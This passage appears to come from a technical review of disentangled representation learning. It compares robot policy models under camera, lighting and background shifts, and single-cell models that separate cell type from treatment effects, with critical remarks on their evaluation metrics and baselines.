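| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Average of the four changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
| Base model with DILL's augmented data | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
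| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

The fairest comparison is with the base model trained on the same altered videos. DILL beats that model by 31 points on average, so the extra data alone do not explain the gain. DILL also loses almost nothing on unaltered scenes. Its 11-point lead over OpenVLA-OFT is less general, because it comes entirely from camera changes. Averaged over the other three types of change, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 73% of the time and DILL 69%.

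Kim and colleagues tested a real robot after swapping the pairings of target colour and viewpoint it had learned. DILL followed the instruction in 80% of trials and the base model in 30%. Under shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which the encoders had not trained on, DILL succeeded in 82% of trials and the base model in 64%. A version that used the current shared code instead of the future one reached 83% on the swapped pairings and 77% under the disturbances. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the invariant code and not from predicting the future. They did not test a base model trained on the augmented data, so part of the gain may come from that data.

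The contents of the codes are harder to judge. In the representation that controls the robot, the same clip under two conditions had an average similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.55 for different clips under the same condition. We cannot tell from the 0.55 how much domain information remains without also knowing the similarity of clips that differ in both content and condition. Kim and colleagues also warn that a background can be misleading in one task and relevant in another, so removing it everywhere may discard useful information.

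### Cells where the domain effect is the question

In cell biology, the domain is often a treatment whose effect the researcher wants to know, rather than a nuisance as in the studies above. Slavutsky and colleagues tested DisCoVR on gene activity measured in 13,999 blood cells from eight people with lupus. Of these cells, 6,548 had been stimulated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers defences against viruses, and 7,451 were controls. The domain is stimulated or control, so the shared code z should hold the cell type and the domain code w should hold the effect of the interferon.

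Slavutsky and colleagues measured leakage by clustering each set of codes and comparing the clusters with the true labels. The score is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

| Model | Stimulation in w | Cell type in z | Stimulation in z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Subspace VAE, no adversarial term | 0.949 | 0.702 | 0.187 |
| Conditional Subspace VAE | 0.939 | 0.406 | 0.002 |
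| DIVA | 0.801 | 0.628 | 0.056 |
| DisCoVR | 0.906 | 0.716 | 0.002 |

Adding the adversarial term to the Conditional Subspace VAE removed information about stimulation from its shared code, but also removed much of the information about cell type. DisCoVR removed the stimulation information and kept the cell type information, but to do so it needed a weight on its adversarial classifier 1,000 times the weight on the reconstruction from z.

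A clustering score can miss leakage. Suppose z is one number, equal to 0 for one cell type and 10 for another, and stimulation adds 1. Sorting the codes into two clusters separates the cell types, so the score for stimulation is zero if both conditions are equally common in each type. Yet z still determines whether each cell was stimulated. A classifier trained to predict stimulation from z would have been a stronger check.

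DisCoVR also identifies genes that respond to interferon, including ISG15 and CXCL10, by finding those that vary much more in the reconstruction from both codes than in the one from z alone. Plain training gives no such list, but a simpler method might. The data contain both conditions, so subtracting the average control cell from the average stimulated cell of the same type estimates the same effect. The experiment does not test prediction for a condition absent from training.

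Separating the factors is more useful when that subtraction is impossible because one combination of conditions is missing. *Disentangling covariate effects on single-cell-resolved epigenomes with DeepDive* describes a suitable test on simulated data about which stretches of DNA are open for use in each cell. The simulation has two conditions with two values each. The researchers removed every cell with one of the four combinations, trained the model on the rest, switched one condition in the model and compared the prediction with the removed cells. They also varied how closely the two conditions were associated, since conditions that always occur together cannot be told apart.

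If a site is open in 20% of young control cells, 30% of old control cells and 50% of young treated cells, adding the two effects predicts 60% for old treated cells. The prediction fails if the treatment's effect changes with age. DeepDive adds the effects in its codes instead of in the measurements, but *What-if effects*, a commentary on the method, identifies the same assumption. It recommends treating the predictions as hypotheses and describes them as most reliable close to the observed data.

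*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) tests its model, PerturbedVAE, on held-out double perturbations, in which a cell receives two interventions at once. The model separates background activity shared by all cells from the factors that respond to an intervention. It predicted the average response to unseen pairs better than GEARS, a graph neural network. That result concerns deep learning models and does not show that PerturbedVAE beats a simple baseline that adds the effects of the two single interventions.

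At the level of individual cells, both GEARS and the additive baseline had a negative R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of each condition. If that is the true average of the held-out cells, no method that predicts a single profile per condition can score above zero, because the average already minimises the squared error. The negative scores are therefore weak evidence against the additive baseline, though they show that it leaves out the variation between cells.

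*scDRP* estimates the effect of a treatment on each individual cell. It separates the codes, then uses *optimal transport* to pair treated with untreated cells in a way that minimizes the total distance between them. Sequencing destroys a cell, so nobody can measure the same cell with and without the treatment. Researchers can therefore check the predicted average for a group of cells against data, but not the predicted effect on any one cell.
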